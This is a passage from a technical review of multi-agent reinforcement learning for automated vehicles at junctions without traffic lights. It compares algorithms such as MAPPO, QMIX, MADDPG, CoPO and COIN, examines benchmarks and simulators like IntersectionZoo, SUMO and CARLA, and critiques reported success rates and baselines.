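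Fan and colleagues use eight reward terms in SIGN-MAPPO. One rewards a car for yielding to a longer queue, and another, which all cars share, rises with the number of vehicles cleared and falls with the number still queuing. The paper gives the sign of each term but not its weight, so readers cannot work out how much each counts relative to the others. Here, too, the reward only partly explains the low collision rate. With the same reward but without the graph network and the two components that deal with intentions, 3.89% of vehicles collided, against 0.10% for the full method.

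The same trade-off can appear in the score researchers use to evaluate a finished policy. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) adds 1 point for each vehicle that exits and subtracts 1 for each vehicle that collides. It also deducts points for uncomfortable driving. Ignoring comfort, a policy with 103 exits and one two-car crash scores 101, while a policy with 100 exits and no crash scores 100.

### MAPPO: small changes to the policy

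Once the reward is fixed, an algorithm has to turn experience into a better policy. MAPPO is the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the new policy with the one that collected the data:

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

J = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

Here o is the car's observation, a is the action it took, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Fan and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose Stop half the time in some situation, and stopping turned out well. Raising the probability to 60% brings ρ to 1.2. Above that, J stops rising, so this batch of experience gives no reason to raise the probability further. If stopping turned out badly, J stops rising once the probability falls to 40%. Because the formula takes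 the minimum, clipping does not apply when an earlier update has made a bad action more likely, and the gradient pushes the probability back down.

PPO's small policy updates suit a junction where several cars learn at once, because each car's new policy changes the environment for the others. PPO also works with either discrete actions, such as Stop and Go, or continuous acceleration. But it reuses each batch of data only a few times, which gave it a reputation for needing a lot of simulation.

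Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared MAPPO, whose critic receives global information, with IPPO, whose critic receives only what the agent itself observes. In StarCraft battles, the two performed similarly, and both did at least as well as QMIX on most maps with the same number of samples. In the card game Hanabi, IPPO scored 24.0 points and MAPPO 23.9 with two players, but with five players IPPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. The tests covered games and simple simulated tasks, not driving.

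By this definition, SIGN-MAPPO is closer to IPPO, despite its name, because its critic uses the same graph of nearby traffic as the car's policy. Fan and colleagues call the training centralised because it pools experience from all the cars.

### QMIX: adding up the cars' values

QMIX estimates a separate value Qᵢ for each car's possible actions and combines these values into one for the team. The combining network can take many forms, subject to one constraint:

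Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every car

The team's value never falls when one car's value rises, so if each car chooses its own highest-value action, the combined choice is best for the team according to f. The cars therefore need no central computer after training. The method suits short lists of actions, such as Go and Yield, because each car must compare the values of all its actions.

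The constraint prevents the team's value function from representing the basic conflict at a junction. In the two-car example, the shared reward was −20 for a crash, 4 for an orderly crossing and 0 for a standoff, so A should go if B yields and yield if B goes. But under the constraint, if going has the higher value for A, it must be at least as good for the team as yielding, whatever B does. No monotonic function can therefore reproduce the rewards for all four combinations of actions. If the combinations count equally, the closest fit in squared error gives −20 to the crash and 2.67 to the other three, so an orderly crossing and a standoff have the same value.

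The difficulty disappears when one car clearly arrives first. If A is several seconds ahead, A should go regardless of what B does, and a monotonic function can represent that. QMIX should therefore have the most trouble with near-simultaneous arrivals, where coordination matters most.

### MADDPG: a critic that sees every action

MADDPG, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, gives each car its own critic. During training, the critic takes in the observations and actions of all N cars. The policy is deterministic, so it outputs one action instead of probabilities. As Liu and colleagues set it out, the method changes the policy's parameters θᵢ in the direction

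∇J = E[∇πᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(o₁, …, o_N, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ]

The first factor shows how to adjust the network so that car i accelerates slightly more. The second measures how the critic's estimate would change if that car alone did so. The critic learns by minimising (y − Qᵢ)², where y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′. This target is the car's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, computed with slowly updated copies of the networks.

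This form suits continuous control of the accelerator, and it can represent the go-or-yield conflict because the critic need not be monotonic. It can also reuse old experience many times. Each car can have its own reward, so the cars' goals can differ. However, the critic's input grows with each added vehicle, and the basic version requires a fixed number of vehicles, which is a poor fit for a junction where cars come and go.

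### Which car earned the reward

A shared reward encourages cooperation but does not show which cars produced the result. For example, a team might earn 4 points when car A goes, car B yields to it, and car C drives along a path that crosses neither of theirs. If all three cars learn only from that total, C's behaviour gets as much credit as B's, although C contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on global values alone can produce "lazy agents", which rely on the good actions of others.

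COMA, a method from 2018, compares the actual outcome with what would have happened on average if one car had chosen differently while the others did the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

The sum, called a counterfactual baseline, runs over the car's possible actions a′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other cars. Suppose B's policy yields three-quarters of the time. If A goes, B's yielding leads to 4 points and B's going leads to −20, so B's baseline is ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 20 = −2. B's advantage for yielding is 4 − (−2) = 6.

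If A's policy is to go half the time, its baseline is 2, because the team would have earned 0 if both cars had waited. A's advantage is 2. For C, every action leads to 4 points, so its baseline is also 4, its advantage is 0, and its policy doesn't change. B, the car that gave way, gets the most credit.

Credit is harder to assign when another part of the system overrides a car's choice, as the ranking in SIGN-MAPPO does when it changes Go to Stop. Fan and colleagues train the policy on the action the car requested but use the reward that followed the changed action, so a safe outcome can count in favour of an unsafe request. This makes it important that they also penalise every Go that the ranking overturns and add an extra loss, strongest early in training, that pushes the policy towards the action the ranking would select. Over 300 training episodes, the share of requests that the ranking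 changed fell from about 40% to 20–25%.

### CoPO: how much a neighbour's reward counts

Researchers can train each car to give some weight to its neighbours' rewards as well as its own, instead of giving every car the same reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, developed one such method, CoPO, to simulate realistic traffic. They found both extremes unsuitable because cars that maximise only their own reward become aggressive, while cars that maximise the group's total reward may sacrifice themselves in ways that real drivers would not.

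CoPO averages the rewards of the cars within a set radius and combines that average, rᴺ, with the car's own reward r:

rᶜ = r cos φ + rᴺ sin φ

At an angle φ of 0° the car is rewarded only for its own outcome, at 90° only for its neighbours' outcomes, and at −90° for harming its neighbours. Suppose yielding lowers a car's own reward by 1 point and raises its neighbours' average reward by 2. Yielding is then worth −1 to the car at 0° and 0.71 at 45°. The car starts to gain from yielding once tan φ exceeds ½, at about 27°.

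In a preliminary experiment at a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained cars with random angles φ between 0° and 90° and gave each car its angle as an input. When they later set the same angle for all the cars, the success rate was highest at an intermediate value. Finding that value by hand for every road would be slow, so CoPO learns φ in two steps. The cars first update their policy using the combined reward. The algorithm then calculates how a different φ would have changed that update and whether the resulting policy would have raised the average reward of all the cars, and adjusts φ accordingly. CoPO learns a mean and a spread for φ instead of a single value, so some cars give more weight to their own reward than others do.

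Later tests by Zhang and colleagues showed only a modest benefit from CoPO. At an intersection, 75.2% of vehicles succeeded with CoPO, compared with 70.0% with IPPO, in which each car learns from its own reward. At a roundabout the figures were 69.0% and 67.0%, and at a narrowing road CoPO did slightly worse, with 70.6% against 71.5%.

### MA-GA-DDPG: attention as a guide to priority

Liu and colleagues added attention to each car's policy network in MADDPG. The network scores every surrounding vehicle and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Two vehicles with scores of 2 and 0 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

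The researchers also use these weights to rank the vehicles by the total attention each receives from all the CAVs. Higher-ranked vehicles get priority at the junction, on the grounds that a vehicle attracting a lot of attention is important or dangerous. Liu and colleagues relate this ranking to level-k reasoning, a theory of how people play games in which a level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. The algorithm mainly takes an order of priority from this theory and does not calculate each driver's best response.

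A "safety inspector" checks the CAVs in that order. It predicts every vehicle's path for the next five steps and counts the points where paths conflict. If a CAV's chosen action leads to a conflict, the inspector replaces it with the action that leads to the fewest conflicts. Unlike Fan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues store the corrected action for training, so the critic links each reward to the action the CAV took.

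The tests used a junction with one lane per approach and four CAVs, one from each direction, mixed with simulated human drivers. A run counted as a success if all four CAVs arrived without a collision. Over 100 random runs, plain MADDPG succeeded in 44%, MADDPG with attention in 72% and the full method in 86%. Liu and colleagues did not test the ranking and the inspector separately, so the 14-point gain from adding both cannot be divided between them. The full method succeeded in 84.5% of runs on two-lane junctions and 82.0% on three-lane junctions.

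The cars also left larger gaps. Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict point and the next one reaching it. When all the human drivers behaved alike, the average rose from 1.30 seconds under MADDPG to 3.61 seconds under the full method. The paper reports this as a 64% increase, but it divides the difference by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives an increase of 178%.

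Attention does not always reduce collisions. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 6.68% of vehicles collided under a version of MAPPO with attention, which was more than under plain MAPPO and about the same as when every car at the front of its lane simply went (6.56%).

Liu and colleagues also ran their policies on four automotive control computers, one for each CAV, connected to the CARLA simulator. The computers produced decisions 20 times a second, and 83.1% of runs at a two-lane junction succeeded, close to the 84.5% in pure simulation. This shows that the policy runs fast enough on the kind of hardware used in cars, although the vehicles, sensor data and road were still simulated.

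### COIN: one critic for the car and one for the group

Zhang and colleagues train two critics to account for both a car's own reward and the group's. The individual critic estimates the car's own future reward from its observation and action. The global critic estimates the average future reward of all the vehicles from their positions, speeds and actions. The policy learns to raise both estimates. The method builds on TD3, so each critic has two copies, and training uses the lower of the two copies' estimates.

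After training, a car uses only its own observation of 91 numbers. Of these, 72 come from a simulated lidar with a range of 50 metres, and the rest describe the car's motion, the edges of the road and the next two points on its route. The policy outputs steering and acceleration or braking.

Most of the new design is in the global critic. For each pair of cars, one network learns to predict the first car's next observation, state and reward from what both cars are doing, compressing the second car's influence into 20 numbers. A graph attention network then weights all the cars and combines their information. These networks can be large because the cars don't need them after training.

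The main test used a four-way intersection without traffic lights in the MetaDrive simulator. Each episode began with 30 vehicles, and new ones replaced those that reached their destinations. Zhang and colleagues trained each method eight times and ran 20 test episodes after each training run, or 160 per method. The rates below are shares of vehicles.

| Method | What guides the policy | Success | Collision | Off the road |
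|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | Individual and global critics | 88.78% | 3.94% | 4.13% |
| CoPO | Own and neighbours' rewards (PPO) | 75.20% | 16.35% | 5.86% |
| TraCo | Counterfactual credit among cars within 40 metres | 73.08% | 19.21% | 7.52% |
| ITD3 | Individual critic only (TD3) | 72.66% | 21.82% | 5.61% |
| IPPO | Individual critic only (PPO) | 69.96% | 18.00% | 8.01% |
| CPPO | PPO with a critic that sees all cars | 65.68% | 24.39% | 8.59% |

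COIN's collision rate was about a quarter of CoPO's. The two methods also use different underlying algorithms, so ITD3 is the closer comparison, and COIN's advantage over it is just as clear. The choice of algorithm matters more at the narrowing road, where CoPO reached 70.61%, ITD3 87.87% and COIN 96.33%. The difference between CoPO and ITD3 accounts for most of the gap between CoPO and COIN. At the roundabout, with 40 vehicles, COIN reached 90.68% and ITD3 81.12%. CPPO did worse than IPPO at the intersection, so giving a critic more information does not help by itself.

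COIN's failure rate is still high for driving. The paper's safety and efficiency scores imply that in an average episode, about 75 vehicles arrived and nearly 7 crashed or left the road.

Success also fell as traffic grew. Zhang and colleagues tested the policies trained with 30 vehicles in traffic that started with 6 to 36 vehicles. COIN's success rate stayed above 90% with fewer than 24 vehicles and dropped to 84% with 36, still about 10 points ahead of the next-best method.

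COIN gives the group's interest less weight than its name suggests. A car's objective is its own reward plus the average reward of all active vehicles. With 30 vehicles, a car that gives up 1 point by waiting also lowers the average by a thirtieth of a point, so the other cars must gain more than 31 points in total before waiting raises its objective. The average therefore gives a car little reason to help one other driver, and matters mainly where a single car can hold up or endanger many. A car has a reason to avoid crashes even without the average, because avoiding them benefits the car itself.

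### Does COIN's counterfactual baseline have an effect?

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a counterfactual baseline, which is meant to isolate each car's contribution to the group. The policy minimises

L = −E[Qᴵ(o, μ(o)) + Qᴳ(o, μ(o), s, a₋ᵢ) − V(o, s, a₋ᵢ)]

Qᴵ and Qᴳ are the individual and global critics, V is the baseline, μ(o) is the action the policy chooses, s is the state of all the cars, and a₋ᵢ denotes the other cars' actions. Training updates the policy by following the gradient of L with respect to the policy's parameters, which appear only in μ(o). V does not contain μ(o), so its gradient is zero. The other cars' actions do not depend on these parameters either, because they come from stored experience.

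Suppose, for example, that the global critic assigns an acceleration a the value 5 − (a − 1)², and the policy currently chooses a = 0. The value is 4 and the slope is 2, so training raises the acceleration. Subtracting a baseline of 3 lowers the value to 1 but leaves the slope at 2, so the update is the same as with any other baseline or none.

The baseline matters in COMA because the policy is a set of probabilities and the update for each sampled action is proportional to its advantage. Subtracting a baseline therefore changes the size and sometimes the direction of that update. COIN's deterministic policy doesn't need this correction, because the slope of Qᴳ is already a counterfactual comparison. It shows how the group's value would change if this car alone acted differently.

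The baseline could still have an indirect effect through the critic. Zhang and colleagues describe one central network that produces both the global values and V. If the two share layers, learning to predict V could improve the features that Qᴳ uses, and so change the slope of Qᴳ. But the baseline has its own graph attention network, so the two could share only the layers that process the inputs, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they do.

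The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, do not settle the question either. At the intersection the results were:

| Version of COIN | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.78% | 3.94% |
| Without the pairwise network | 84.70% | 6.01% |
| Without graph attention | 81.91% | 11.29% |
| Without either | 67.56% | 22.74% |

None of these versions removes only the baseline. According to the paper, the version in the last row removes only the two interaction networks, so it should keep the global objective and the baseline. It still did worse than ITD3, which has neither and reached 72.66%. At the roundabout, it succeeded slightly less often than ITD3 (80.09% against 81.12%) but had fewer collisions. The gain at the intersection therefore seems to depend on how well the global critic represents the other cars.

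Success also fell to 83.30% when the graph included only cars within 40 metres, and to 85.92% when attention replaced the pairwise prediction network.

There is no evidence yet that the baseline V contributes to COIN's results. Two more training runs would show whether it does. One would remove V from the policy's loss, which should change nothing beyond random variation. The other would train the critic without V to show whether shared layers help.

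### COIN on small robots

Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated COIN with eight wheeled robots, each about 20 by 23 centimetres, at a model intersection. The trained policy produced trajectories in simulation. Software then extracted waypoints from them and built a graph to coordinate their execution. The robots followed the waypoints while a motion-capture system with infrared cameras tracked their positions. Other vehicles in the scene existed only in the simulation.

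The robots crossed without colliding, but the paper gives no success rate or number of trials. The demonstration shows that small robots can follow COIN's trajectories when an external system locates them precisely. The robots' wheels let them move in any direction, including sideways, so they could follow some paths that a car could not. The demonstration does not test whether the policy can drive from a vehicle's own sensors, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. They also note that the reward does not include comfort, and that the policy may make vehicles move abruptly or stray from their lanes because training sets no explicit constraints on vehicle dynamics.

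## Building the test traffic: how many vehicles, junctions and layouts

A success rate applies only to the traffic in which researchers measured it. With the same policy, COIN's success rate fell when the same junction got busier. To judge a success rate, readers need to know how many vehicles and junctions the test included, and whether the policy was trained at those junctions.

### Counting vehicles

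Some studies count the vehicles present at the same moment, and others count those that pass through in an hour or an episode. The number present is the better guide to how hard coordination is. Five vehicles form 10 pairs that might conflict, and thirty form 435. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, converts one count into the other:

average number present = arrivals per second × average seconds in the area

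At 600 vehicles an hour and 15 seconds each, 2.5 vehicles are present on average.

SIGN-MAPPO used 90 vehicles per episode, in episodes of up to 600 seconds. Vehicles took 35 seconds on average to get from 55 metres before the stop line to the far side, so about five were there at a time if they arrived throughout a full episode, or about ten if they all got through in half of one. COIN's main test had 30 vehicles at once, but that count covers the whole map and not only the last 55 metres, so the comparison is loose. Successful vehicles in COIN took about 510 steps, which implies a flow of roughly 2,100 vehicles an hour if each step lasted a tenth of a second, MetaDrive's usual setting.

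### Counting layouts

A layout consists of the approaches, the lanes and the angles between them. A scenario adds the vehicles, with their starting positions, speeds and routes. The 72 configurations in MAPS are 18 scenarios on one layout, each rotated to four orientations. Rotation leaves the traffic problem the same but gives the network something new to learn, because the network receives a car's position only as map coordinates, which differ between a car from the north and a car from the east.

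Tests with few layouts can still be realistic. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses two layouts copied from real roads in Aachen: a junction without lights, with 12 vehicles, and a roundabout with 16. A further stage uses drone recordings of traffic at the two sites, with the vehicles' actual dimensions.

The table compares these studies with an early one, *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and with three projects that the rest of this section covers in more detail: the set of US junctions in *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), the city network in *HONEST-CAV* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), and the test platform *OpenCDA-MARL*.

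| Study | Simulator | Junctions at once | Layouts | Vehicles controlled | Vehicles in total | New layouts in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO, 2026 (Fan and colleagues) | SUMO | 1 | 3 | Half of the traffic | 90 per episode | Yes, two |
| MAPS, 2026 (Lifshits and colleagues) | HighwayEnv | 1 | 1, turned four ways | 3, or 5 in a transfer test | 5 at once | No |
| COIN, 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | MetaDrive | 1 | 3 | All | 30 at once (40 at the roundabout) | No, only new densities |
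| HONEST-CAV, 2026 (Zhang, Wan and colleagues) | SUMO | 16 | 1 network | 16 traffic lights learn; 60% of cars follow speed plans | One city district's demand | No |
| *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2026 | SigmaRL | 1 | 2 | All | 12 or 16 at once | Unclear |
| Roadside controller, 2025 (Yu and colleagues) | CARLA | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 5 at once | Yes, one |
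| *OpenCDA-MARL*, 2025 | CARLA | 1 | 2 variants of one junction | Varies | 100 to 500 an hour | No |
| MA-GA-DDPG, 2024 (Liu and colleagues) | Their own | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, plus human-driven cars | Unclear |
| IntersectionZoo, 2024 (Jayawardana and colleagues) | SUMO | 1, plus its neighbours | 16,334 | A third of the traffic | Depends on the junction | Yes, another city |
| Image-based driving, 2024 (Cederle and colleagues) | SMARTS | 1 | 1 | All | 600 an hour in tests | No |
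| *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019 | CARLA | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 at once | No |

Ten of the eleven studies cover one junction at a time. The eleventh, HONEST-CAV, covers more than one, but it applies reinforcement learning to the traffic lights rather than the cars. The number of vehicles has not grown steadily over time. The 2019 study put three cars at a junction on CARLA's Town03 map, two going straight and one turning left. Six years later, Yu and colleagues used only five vehicles on the same map.

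### What the simulators leave out

HighwayEnv is the simplest of the five main simulators. It moves cars by basic equations for speed and heading, and gives the policy exact positions and speeds, with no sensor noise or delay. Lifshits and colleagues say they deliberately chose this simplicity to separate coordination from everything else that can go wrong. They recorded zero collisions, but only with cars that always knew where they were and responded as expected. Nobody has tested the plan on a car that detects another car late or brakes on a wet road.

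SUMO was built to simulate traffic flow, and it can simulate a whole city. Vehicles follow their lanes, and a car-following formula sets each one's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. A policy therefore chooses a speed, or just Stop or Go, and does not steer. By default, SUMO also limits each car to a speed that its formula calculates as safe, and it does not check for collisions between crossing vehicles inside a junction. Researchers can change both settings, so a collision rate from SUMO is hard to interpret without knowing which settings they used.

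MetaDrive uses a physics engine and its cars steer, so COIN's results include vehicles that left the road, which SUMO's lane-bound cars cannot do. MetaDrive's sensors are simplified. COIN's lidar gives 72 distance readings, without the stray or missing points of a real scanner. SMARTS combines physical models for the learning vehicles with background traffic from SUMO. A study's design determines how much of this it uses. Cederle and colleagues let each car choose between two speeds, so their results provide little evidence about how a car handles.

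CARLA, the most detailed of the simulators, renders camera and lidar data, varies the weather and models how each vehicle responds to throttle, brake and steering. Researchers usually choose from a few ready-made towns. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used six of them and avoided a newer version of CARLA because it came with only two maps. Studies in CARLA don't necessarily test perception. For example, Yu and colleagues' roadside controller received a ready-made bird's-eye view.

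Detailed simulation takes more computing time, but that alone doesn't explain why the scenes are small. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a CARLA study at a T-junction with up to 450 vehicles and pedestrians, though adding scripted traffic takes less computation than training more cars. Some researchers have instead built training simulators for speed. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), Nocturne runs two-dimensional scenes at over 2,000 steps per second, and the newer GPUDrive and PufferDrive are much faster. At a tenth of a second per step, Nocturne simulates an hour of traffic in 18 seconds.

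### Junctions the policy has not seen

Testing a policy on a layout it did not train on is called zero-shot transfer. Fan and colleagues trained SIGN-MAPPO with three lanes on each approach and ran the same policy on two-lane and six-lane versions of the junction. Every vehicle got across in both.

| Test | Vehicles in a collision | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 0.00% | 21.9 s |
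| Two lanes | 0.27% | 22.0 s |
| Six lanes | 0.09% | 18.1 s |
| Low demand | 0.19% | 15.2 s |
| High demand | 0.10% | 44.7 s |

Demand changed the crossing time far more than the number of lanes did. SIGN-MAPPO probably transferred well partly because some of its parts don't learn. SUMO steers the cars, and a fixed ranking resolves competing requests at any junction where the routes and their conflicts are known. All the layouts had four approaches, so the tests don't show how the method would perform at a T-junction or a skewed crossing.

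A better test would make the new junctions progressively harder, to show where a policy starts to fail. The CARLA review describes one study that trained a policy on a left turn at a single junction, then tested it at four others of increasing complexity.

More layouts don't help much if the traffic on them is easy. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopDistill* that a conventional planner with fixed paths already resolves many routine encounters. The cases worth learning from are rarer, such as a blocked path or a chain of cars that all yield to one another. The researchers therefore run the planner on the training scenes first, rank the scenes by collisions, unfinished trips and delay, and then train on a mix of the worst scenes and fresh ones.

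The method was tested at a merge, a roundabout and an intersection, with four shares of CAVs. Its success rate was 2.1 to 27.1 percentage points higher than the planner's, depending on the setting. Results from only one setting could have made the method look either barely useful or very good.

### IntersectionZoo: thousands of real junctions

To address the shortage of layouts, Jayawardana and colleagues reconstructed 16,334 junctions with traffic lights in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. Lane lengths, lane counts, turn lanes and speed limits come from OpenStreetMap, gradients from the US Geological Survey and traffic volumes from transport departments. They did not have the real signal timings, so they searched for the best fixed plan at each junction. They also simulated the neighbouring junctions, whose lights determine when cars arrive.

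IntersectionZoo's "one million" scenarios are its 16,334 layouts under different conditions. Four seasons, two times of day, two engine types and four shares of automated cars make 64 combinations per layout, or about 1.05 million scenarios. (The paper mentions four shares but lists five, which would make 1.31 million.) These conditions add no new roads, but unlike the rotations in MAPS, they change the task, because temperature and engine type affect emissions and the time of day affects traffic.

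The task is eco-driving. Automated cars control their acceleration to reduce the emissions of all vehicles, including human-driven ones, without making trips much longer. They minimise

J = Σ (emissions of vehicle i + λTᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the vehicle's travel time and λ sets how much time counts. A car that rolls gently towards a red light saves fuel itself and also makes the cars behind it drive more smoothly. As in CoPO, users can reward a car for its own result, for the fleet's average or for a mixture.

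The benchmark compares each policy with a model of human driving that the researchers fitted to recorded trajectories. A policy's emission savings at a junction count as zero if it reduces the number of vehicles that get through, because otherwise it could score well by holding cars back.

Jayawardana and colleagues tested four algorithms in traffic where a third of the vehicles were automated. The previous section covered PPO and MAPPO. DDPG is the single-agent method on which MADDPG builds, and GCRL uses a graph network to model cooperation between cars.

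| Trained on | Tested on | Algorithms | Result against human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 282 junctions | The same city | All four | Many failures for every algorithm, fewest for DDPG |
| Atlanta, 621 junctions | The same city | All four | Many failures for every algorithm, fewest for DDPG |
| Artificial junctions | Combinations of features left out of training | PPO, DDPG | Human driving better in almost all cases |
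| Salt Lake City | Atlanta | PPO, DDPG | Poor for both |

A failure means higher emissions or fewer vehicles through the junction than with human drivers. The paper presents the outcomes as histograms of the savings on each approach road, not as one average per algorithm, so a few large savings cannot hide many failures. MAPPO and GCRL, the two methods designed for several agents, did worse than PPO and DDPG, and the researchers dropped them from the later tests.

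In the tests by Jayawardana and colleagues, the algorithms already failed in the city where they had trained. A policy that drives badly there will usually drive badly elsewhere too, so the poor results in Atlanta don't show how much performance was lost by changing cities. The results therefore show something slightly different from the team's conclusion that popular algorithms struggle to generalise.

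The test with artificial junctions has the same problem. In training, traffic ranged from 100 to 600 vehicles an hour, lane length from 100 to 775 metres and the speed limit from 16 to 20 m/s. The junctions held back for the test were well within those ranges, with 400 to 500 vehicles an hour, lanes of 325 to 500 metres, limits of 17 to 18 m/s and similarly narrow ranges for the lights. If the features were drawn evenly and independently, only about one artificial junction in 7,400 would have fallen within the excluded ranges, so excluding them removed almost nothing from training. The policies were trained on very similar junctions and still did worse than the human-driving model. This is more likely because they never learned to drive well at such junctions than because the combination of features was unfamiliar.

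It is also uncertain how much of this is due to the algorithms. The researchers trained each algorithm four times and kept the best policy, which favours them, but they used the default settings of a standard software library, and tuning might have improved the results. Each run had 5,000 episodes, or about 18 per junction in Salt Lake City and 8 in Atlanta if spread evenly, though the researchers chose this length so that further training would bring no improvement.

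### What traffic lights change

Traffic lights control who goes at the junctions in IntersectionZoo, so two cars rarely have to work out which should yield. Each automated car receives the light's colour and the time left in the current phase, and its task is to time its arrival well. Rule-based checks also prevent collisions under the default objective, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a policy is safe at an unsignalised crossing.

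Poor results in IntersectionZoo don't imply poor results at junctions without traffic lights. Eco-driving has to improve on human drivers at a junction whose signals are already well timed, which may leave little to gain on many approach roads. A policy for a junction without lights has a different amount of room to improve and can fail in other ways.

The sensitivity to road and traffic does carry over, because lane length, gradient and demand affect how early a car can react and how many others it meets, with or without lights. Work on unsignalised crossings could also copy the method of sampling many real junctions, holding back a whole city for testing and reporting the result at each junction. Removing the lights from IntersectionZoo's maps would be a quick way to start, but the sample would be biased, because cities put lights at their busier junctions and those without lights tend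 to be smaller and quieter.

### Networks of several junctions

Studies of a single junction usually assume that the road beyond it is clear. In a city, a queue at the next junction can grow back until it blocks the first, in which case crossing the first faster may only move the delay. Jayawardana and colleagues treat junctions separately because optimising all the junctions in a city as large as Los Angeles together is impractical, and they assume that traffic stays below the level at which such queues form.

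HONEST-CAV covers 16 junctions in a four-by-four network in Hangzhou, with demand calibrated to real traffic. Each traffic light is a learning agent. Once per cycle, it receives the traffic density, average speed, queue length and share of CAVs for each of its 12 lanes, then sets the length of the next cycle and the division of green time. All the lights share a reward that rises with the number of vehicles passing and falls as queues grow. Another program predicts the next green phase, and the CAVs plan their speed to arrive during it. Their planner learned by imitating an optimiser, not by reinforcement learning.

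| Control | Idling per vehicle | Average speed | Energy per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 49.8 s | 8.21 m/s | 11.71 L |
| Lights that learn separately | 47.1 s | 8.51 m/s | 11.32 L |
| Lights with a shared reward | 36.3 s | 8.72 m/s | 10.99 L |
| Shared reward, and speed plans for 60% of cars | 27.0 s | 8.84 m/s | 10.51 L |

Idling fell by less than 3 seconds when the traffic lights at each junction learned separately, and by more than 13 when they learned with a shared reward. Cooperation between neighbouring junctions therefore seems to matter, at least for traffic lights. The speed plans cut idling by another 9 seconds but raised the average speed by only 1.4%. Cars with a plan slow down early and roll towards the light instead of standing at it, so most of the idling they avoid doesn't shorten their trips.

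Zhang, Wan and colleagues averaged each result over 50 simulations with different random seeds, but ran all of them on the network used for training. They mention various network sizes in their conclusion but report experiments on only this network.

*Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control...* (2025) is closer to the problem of crossing without lights. In its network, traffic lights manage some junctions and vehicles trained by reinforcement learning control the others. Congestion depended strongly on the combination of where trips started and ended and the share of trained vehicles. A single-junction study fixes the trip pattern when it sets how many cars come from each side. The study measured waiting time, so its result concerns traffic flow and not safety.

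Some larger benchmarks leave out the crossing itself. *URB* has 29 real road networks, but its automated vehicles learn which route to take.

### OpenCDA-MARL: a common test

Results for the same method in the same simulator can disagree. In the benchmark that accompanies MetaDrive 0.2.5, IPPO succeeded 71.9% of the time at the intersection, close to the 70.0% that Zhang and colleagues found for it when they tested COIN. At the narrowing road, IPPO succeeded 24.0% of the time in the benchmark but 71.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The number of vehicles, the reward, the software version or the scoring could explain the gap, and knowing only the simulator and the method is not enough to tell which.

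OpenCDA-MARL is meant to give researchers the same conditions. It extends *OpenCDA* (2021), a framework that connects CARLA with SUMO and provides ready-made software for perception, planning, control and communication. The extension adds an interface for multi-agent learning, rule-based drivers for comparison and multi-agent versions of four algorithms: DQN, PPO, SAC and TD3. Each car observes 43 numbers, some based on predicted time to collision, and earns a reward for slowing down when a neighbouring vehicle is at risk.

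The version based on SAC got every vehicle through in light traffic and clearly outperformed the rule-based drivers at 300 vehicles an hour, which the paper calls heavy congestion. If 300 is the total for the junction, a car arrives every 12 seconds, and if each takes 20 seconds to cross, fewer than two are present on average. Cederle and colleagues tested at twice that rate with a single lane on each approach, so vehicle counts are a better basis for comparing studies than labels such as "heavy".

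Radar Lab's *OpenCDA-MARL Cooperative Intersection Benchmark Dataset* (2025) contains two map variants of a 12-lane junction from CARLA's Town05, traffic files for 100 to 500 vehicles an hour and eight trained policies. Seven of the policies were trained at 300 vehicles an hour and one at 400. Other researchers can rerun the policies or test a new method on identical traffic, which is harder to do with most of the studies in the table. But because the dataset covers only one junction, researchers can't use it to tell whether a ranking of methods would hold at another.

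## Measuring the gain: baselines, repeated runs and conventional control

The size of an improvement depends on the baseline, the method that researchers compare theirs with, even when the traffic is identical. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning to Manage Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Tomorrow's Intersections*, Guillen-Perez and Cano (2022) report that their learned controller, adv.RAIM, cut travel time by 59% compared with traffic lights running the worst of four fixed timings. The reduction was 31% compared with a light that adapts to traffic, and 8% compared with an earlier system for coordinating automated cars.

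| Baseline | What a gain over it can show |
|---|---|
| Other learners | The new training method suits the task better, if all methods had equal care in training |
| One vehicle acting alone | Learning or deciding together helps, if the traffic is the same |
| Priority rules | Cars save time by departing from today's rules at junctions without lights |
| First come, first served | The learned crossing order beats the simplest automatic one |
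| Traffic lights | Cars save time without the light, whether or not anything was learned |
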